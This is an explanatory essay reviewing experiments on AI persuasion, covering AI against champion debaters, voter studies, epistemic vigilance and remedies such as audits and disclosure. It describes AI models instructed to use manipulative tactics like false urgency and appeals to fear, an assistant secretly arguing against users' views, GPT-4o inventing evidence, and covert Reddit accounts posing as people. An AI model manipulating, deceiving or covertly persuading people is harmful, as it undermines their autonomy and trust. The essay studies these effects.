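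People may also leave an argument unchallenged because they see no point in answering it. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening, with a language model that always argued against their view. Tomaino and his co-author told some participants that they were talking to a person and others that they were talking to an AI. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less, using fewer words like "but" and "however" and giving fewer reasons for their own view. They also changed their minds more.

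When the researchers asked people about this in pilot studies, many said that an AI couldn't really hold an opinion or that its position was fixed in advance. Tomaino thinks that people enjoy changing someone's mind and make less effort when they don't expect to succeed. Three results fit this explanation. AI's advantage shrank when the researchers told people that the AI was open to persuasion, and also when they gave people the goal of persuading their partner. When people received a message that they couldn't answer, believing that an AI had written it gave it no advantage.

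Defenders of argument generally want persuaders to be open about who they are, so that listeners can discount what they hear. In these experiments, people who believed they were talking to an AI resisted it less. This suggests that an "AI" label protects listeners less than one might expect, though it doesn't justify an AI pretending to be human.

Arguing back may not be a good test of an argument, though. Tomaino explains that people who argue come up with new reasons for what they already believe, which makes them harder to persuade. Someone who believes in a conspiracy theory might be better off arguing less and listening more. But someone whose opinion is right loses some protection by not defending it, and neither person can be sure in advance whether their own opinion is right.

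### How vigilant people are

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber think worries like these underestimate listeners. In a 2010 article on "epistemic vigilance", they and several colleagues argued that communication could not have lasted if people believed whatever they heard. Speakers would have exploited their listeners, who would have done better to stop listening. They concluded that people must have evolved ways to judge who is honest and competent and whether a claim fits what they already know.

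In later work, including *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), Mercier and Sperber describe argument as an honest way to get past this vigilance, because a listener who doesn't trust a speaker's word can still examine the speaker's reasons. They expect people to be lazy and biased when arguing for their own opinions but more demanding when judging other people's arguments, and so to prefer strong arguments to weak ones. The 1981 exam experiment supports this, at least for the students who thought the exam might affect them.

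Some evidence that listeners can test arguments comes from a logic puzzle. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Which cards must you turn over to find out whether every card with a vowel has an even number on the back? The answer is E and 7, since a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, but most people choose E alone or E and 4. In a 1998 study by David Moshman and Molly Geil, 9% of students working alone got it right, compared with 75% of groups that discussed it. A person who sees the answer can usually explain it to the others, and they recognise that it is better than their own.

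In a 2016 experiment, Mercier and three colleagues asked people to solve logic problems and explain their answers. Later they showed participants one of their own answers, with its explanation, and said it was someone else's. Of those who didn't notice the trick, more than half rejected their own argument, and they were more likely to reject it if it was wrong.

But logic puzzles are an easy test of vigilance, because they give listeners all the information they need. The reader choosing a diet could be just as demanding about arguments and still not know which blood test to trust.

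The newer experiments with AI support Mercier and Sperber on one point, that pressure and emotional tactics are less powerful than people fear. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some people talked with Google's Gemini 3 Pro about a public policy, an investment or a food supplement, while others read cards that also favoured one side. In one version, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics such as false promises, false urgency and appeals to fear or guilt. In the other, they gave it a covert goal without suggesting those tactics.

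Another AI model then checked the policy conversations for eight such tactics. It found at least one in 30.3% of the replies from the model instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% of the replies from the other. Yet in those conversations the model instructed to manipulate was no better at changing beliefs, or at getting people to sign a petition or donate money. It did better on some measures in the other conversations, where it strengthened more people's existing opinions about investments and won over more people who had preferred the other supplement. Using more manipulative tactics was therefore not a reliable way to persuade people, though it sometimes seems to have helped.

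The results for individual tactics were also mixed. People changed their minds less in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, as one would expect if they were vigilant. But they changed their minds more when it attacked another group or encouraged them to doubt what was going on around them. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear or guilt because people were already resisting.

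The success of facts and evidence in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments also fits Mercier and Sperber's view. But the experiments don't show that people can tell good evidence from claims that only look like evidence. The instruction that persuaded people most did so even though it made the most persuasive models less accurate. Costello and colleagues found that GPT-4o, when free to invent evidence, promoted conspiracy theories about as well as it debunked them. So people seem to want reasons, but they are not good at checking them in a short conversation on an unfamiliar subject.

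Mercier and Sperber could fairly reply that participants in these experiments lacked most of what people use to check a claim. Each participant talked for a few minutes with a single source and had no one else to ask. In the policy studies, Akbulut and colleagues forbade people to leave the browser window, so that they wouldn't discover that the charities asking for donations were invented. In ordinary life, people can look things up, talk to friends and hear from the other side. More than half of GPT-4o's effect on political opinions disappeared within a month, perhaps partly because people did these things, though they may also just have forgotten its arguments.

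The town meeting is more like the groups that solved the card puzzle than like these private conversations. Most people in the hall don't need to understand load tests, as long as one retired builder does and can explain the point well enough for the others to see he is right. If the engineer sent a chatbot to talk to each household separately, the builder might still spot the weakness in her argument, but his neighbours would not hear about it unless they talked to each other before the vote.

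## Whether skill in argument brings real influence

The engineer would gain little power by sending a chatbot to every household if it argued no better than the neighbours, or if nobody wanted to talk to it. In text conversations, AI now persuades people better than champion debaters do. It is much less clear whether people will listen to it outside an experiment.

### AI against champion debaters

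*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations. In three of the experiments, listeners discussed one of ten British policy proposals with a persuader and rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers didn't tell listeners whether the persuader was a person or an AI. They compared the changes in agreement with those of people who had chatted with an AI model about a non-political topic.

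The human persuaders included 132 ordinary people and 87 of the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. They also included 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations, and 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Four of the debaters were world champions. The debaters chose the proposals, had three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid research, and could win up to £1,000.

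| Human persuaders | How far they moved opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Champion debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Champion debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Of the listeners who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a person, depending on the group of human persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each human persuader's effect separately, and even the largest was 4 points smaller than the AI's.

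Forty-three of the debaters came back for two four-hour coaching sessions. They practised against the AI that had beaten them, and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They then wrote longer messages with more facts, but their improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

Limiting the AI's speed and length made more difference. It normally replied almost at once, with 294 words on average, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and it tied with the coached debaters. The AI's advantage therefore seems to come from how much it can say in the time available, which fits the earlier work on claim density. But an AI that only ties with a champion debater can still hold thousands of conversations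 at once.

The table also suggests that skill matters less among people than one might expect. World-class debaters moved opinion by only 3.6 points more than people with no training. A gifted speaker who wins over a whole country probably owes much of that success to being able to reach so many people.

In the fourth experiment, listeners could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The researchers told the AI to describe what donations achieve, and it raised the average gift by 21.3 pence compared with a neutral conversation. Canvassers from a firm that had collected for the charity for seven years raised it by 6.6 pence, less than a third as much, though their true figure could plausibly be anything from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (2026), Linch objects that decisions about fractions of a pound may not resemble decisions about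 real donations. Hackenburg and colleagues also point to earlier work, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), in which the conversations that changed opinions most were not the ones that best moved people to act.

Most of the effect on opinions wore off. When the researchers surveyed people again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

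### Voters in three countries

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested persuasion before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. People had a short conversation with an AI model that argued for one of the two leading candidates.

In the United States, the model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while the model arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. Wilkins reports in *AI Is Incredibly Good at Changing Voters’ Minds, New Research Finds* that about one in 25 American participants changed their choice of candidate. In Canada and Poland, the models moved opposing voters by around 10 points, and Briefly's *Chatbots Are Surprisingly Effective at Swaying Voters* reports that roughly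 one in ten participants said they would change their vote. These effects were larger than researchers usually find for video advertisements, and about a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

The models persuaded people mainly with facts and evidence, most of it accurate. But in all three countries, the models arguing for right-wing candidates made more false claims, even though the researchers had told them to be truthful. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025), Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai suggest that this reflects imbalances in the information the models draw on. If so, two rival campaigns could use the same model honestly and get arguments of different quality, even if no one intended it.

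Participants knew the AI would try to change their minds, so the experiment didn't depend on hiding its purpose, though it did need people who were willing to talk to the AI.

### Getting people to listen

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) argues that being persuasive is easier than getting someone's attention, and that changing an opinion they already hold is harder still. The smaller effects in the United States fit this, since most voters there had had years to make up their minds about Trump.

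Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, measured how hard it is to get people's attention. They advertised through Meta, the company that owns Facebook, and offered people $1 to talk with a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, 102 sent the chatbot at least one message, and 73, fewer than one in a hundred, sent at least two.

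Chen and colleagues estimated that chatbots could win votes for $48 to $74 each, compared with $100 for video advertisements. But they assumed that chatbots would work as well in a campaign as in a survey, while advertisements would keep only 1% of their effect, the lowest guess from twelve experts they consulted. At the experts' median guess of 14%, a vote won by advertising would cost about $7. The estimates therefore don't show that chatbots are cheaper, and Chen and colleagues say that campaigns would find advertising much easier to expand.

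Some American campaigns used AI chatbots to text voters in the 2026 midterm elections. *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (CBS News, 2026) describes Ace Parsi, a Democrat with little chance of winning in West Virginia, who called himself "personally pretty against AI" but used chatbots because he wanted people to feel that his campaign was listening. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites one campaign's report that 1.7% of the voters it texted replied to its chatbots. Only 10% to 20% of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more, or two to three of every thousand people texted. At that rate, a campaign that texted a million people would still have about 17,000 conversations, though probably with the people most interested in politics, whose minds are often the hardest to change.

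Tadepalli finds no sign that AI persuasion affected the midterms. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it by Republicans. Tadepalli argues that if the advertisements had worked, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. Tadepalli also points to OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations that used its models, in which none of the five operations reached much of a real audience.

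The response rates are better evidence than the election results. The effect of an advertisement made with AI is weak evidence about the effect of a conversation. Anyone persuaded before the last polls would already have been counted in them, and a party can lose ground for many reasons even if its advertisements help it a little. The reports on foreign operations cover only those that OpenAI caught, and a more successful one might have been better hidden. Tadepalli's evidence makes it unlikely that AI transformed the election, but it can't rule out a shift of about a point.

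In one case, AI seemed to be persuasive outside a paid survey. Linch describes how Zurich researchers secretly used AI accounts to post on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change it. The accounts changed people's minds more successfully than about 98% of ordinary users. But these readers had come for arguments, and some accounts lied about who they were. One posed as a rape victim, and another as a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The episode therefore shows what AI can do with a willing audience, but not how much its arguments contributed.

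### An assistant that argues in passing

An assistant that people already use every day doesn't have to attract their attention. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built an assistant and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After giving people four weeks to get used to it, the researchers secretly told it to argue with some of them about universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. Whenever the conversation gave it a natural opening, the assistant made a brief point against the person's view.

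After eight weeks, these people's views had moved by an average of 0.05 points on a five-point scale. Another group used an ordinary assistant for the same eight weeks and then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view. Their views moved by 0.49 points. If the payment had been on a ballot, the covert campaign would have changed support by about 1 percentage point, which could be due to chance. The open conversation would have changed it by 21 points.

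The assistant had few chances to make its covert arguments. After five weeks, only a third of the people in that group had encountered one, so the researchers added an economics story to everyone's daily news summary and suggested economic topics on the home page. Even then, 40% never encountered an argument about basic income. Those who did changed their views much less than people in the open conversation, perhaps because a passing remark is weaker than a discussion. People whose habits gave the assistant more chances heard more than twice as many arguments but were no more persuaded.

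These users were also slightly more likely than other users to say that the assistant was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would struggle to persuade people both secretly and effectively, because pushing harder would make the attempt easier to detect.

This is good evidence against the fear that a company could quietly move opinion on an issue by slipping arguments into unrelated conversations. It is less reassuring about answers to direct questions. Someone who asks an assistant whether basic income is a good idea has raised the subject and wants to hear about it, so a one-sided answer might work more like the open conversation than like a passing remark. In a survey around the 2024 British general election, the UK AI Security Institute found that 32% of chatbot users, or about 13% of eligible voters,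 had used a chatbot for political information. Political questions are still a small part of what people ask assistants. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures for a week in September 2026, when about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting and nearly 6% touched on politics, public policy or social issues.

The design also can't detect any influence that all assistants share. The comparison groups also used an assistant for eight weeks, so if ordinary assistants gradually change how users think about the economy, every group would have changed in the same way and the experiment would have shown no difference. To measure this shared influence, researchers would need to compare people who use assistants with similar people who don't, probably over years and on many subjects.

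Each method therefore misses something. Paid conversations show what an argument can do once it has someone's attention. Response rates show how rarely strangers give a campaign that attention, but reveal little about a trusted assistant. An eight-week experiment can measure the effect of an assistant in use but may be too short to detect slow changes, although Velez and colleagues found no clear sign that the effect grew from week to week.

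### Who would gain

Cheap persuasion could spread influence more widely. If a village campaigning against the new bridge can rent the same model as the engineer's company, the engineer's greater skill as a speaker no longer matters much. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that small charities and grassroots activists could compete better with rich rivals. They add that people might be better informed, since the models persuade by supplying information, but this depends on whether that information is more accurate than the campaigning people would otherwise have heard. Parsi's campaign is a modest example, because a candidate with few volunteers could talk with far more voters than he could have reached on foot.

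Once everyone has access to a skilled arguer, the advantage goes to whoever can get people to listen, which is easier with money and fame. Hackenburg and colleagues note that online messages differ much more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are.

The firms that make the most-used assistants already have people's attention, and Hackenburg and colleagues think these firms could gain power even if every campaign had equal access to their models. A firm could decide which positions its models will argue for. It could also favour one side by accident, as the uneven accuracy in Lin and colleagues' experiments suggests. The village would then be at a disadvantage, and might never know it, even with a model as capable as the company's.

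Competition between these firms would help most if their models made different mistakes. The 1,001 voters who followed nine advisers did as well as voters who judged alone, but only because the advisers' errors were independent. Liwei Jiang and colleagues found in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) that language models from different firms often gave strikingly similar answers to the same open-ended requests. When they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, most answers described time as a river or a weaver. If the models are as alike on political questions, having nine assistants could be little better than having one.

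It is harder to show that people's own opinions are becoming more alike. In a 2023 experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, people wrote about whether social media is good for society, using a writing assistant that favoured one answer. Both their posts and the opinions they gave afterwards leaned towards the assistant's side, so a shared assistant could move many people's opinions in the same direction. Tomaino began his research by asking whether AI's biases could become ours. But in his experiments, as in Velez and colleagues', the AI argued against whatever each person already thought, which pushes people in different directions. Neither set of experiments could therefore show whether opinions become less varied in a population that consults the same few models.

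### Remedies for lies and for honest argument

Fact-checking works best against false claims, such as the engineer's invented crack. It has to come from outside the conversation, because listeners are poor at spotting falsehoods. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, whether listeners felt their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were false. Developers can check a model's claims before people see them, or tell the model to be accurate, as Costello and colleagues did. But fact-checking would not catch the speech that leaves out the load test, because every sentence in it is true.

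Independent audits could catch some of these omissions. Velez and colleagues suggest that outsiders could regularly ask chatbots the same questions and check whether the answers become more political, since even covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot says. An auditor could also ask a model to argue for the bridge and then against it, and check whether facts from one argument are missing when someone just asks for advice. Unlike a fact-checker, the auditor would have to judge which omissions matter.

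A rule that persuaders must disclose their aims would deal with the kind of covert persuasion that Velez and colleagues tested, and it fits Kant's test, but it may not reduce persuaders' influence much. People in the openly persuasive conversation about basic income could tell that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and they still moved about ten times as far as people who received hidden arguments. Chen and colleagues found that a chatbot was equally persuasive whether it called itself an AI or a human. Knowing which way a persuader leans may weaken its influence more than knowing whether it is an AI. Velez and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Matthew DiGiuseppe and Joshua Robison in which models were less persuasive when people thought the models were politically biased.

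Presenting both sides addresses the omission itself. Before their main experiment, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with the assistant, which gave some of them a favourable view and others a balanced account of its pros and cons. Those given the favourable view ended up more positive about social media than those given the balanced account. The difference was about half as large as the change in views on basic income that the open conversation later produced, and about 60% of it remained three weeks later. An assistant that gives both sides can avoid that push, but balance is misleading when nearly all the good evidence is on one side.

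Limits on volume weaken honest and dishonest persuaders alike. Holding the AI to human length and speed removed about 30% of its effect on opinion. Listeners also felt they had learned less, so the limit has a drawback when the information is good. It also doesn't limit how many people a persuader reaches, which causes the problem when the engineer gives her complete and honest speech in every town. A government could limit that too, but it would be silencing someone who had done nothing wrong, and towns with bad bridges would lose her advice.

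Opposing arguments are the best remedy for that speech, because they leave her free to speak and give her listeners someone else to learn from. They also help against selective reporting of findings, provided the second engineer knows about the load test. But each conversation in the experiments by Hackenburg, Lin and their colleagues presented only one side, so we can't tell from them how much of the effect would survive a good reply. A reply also has to reach the people who heard the original argument. If fewer than one person in a hundred will talk with a chatbot for a dollar, few will look for the case against something they have just come to believe. The town meeting avoids this problem by putting both engineers in front of the same audience. An assistant could also include the strongest objection in its answer, though the firm that makes it would then be choosing the objection.
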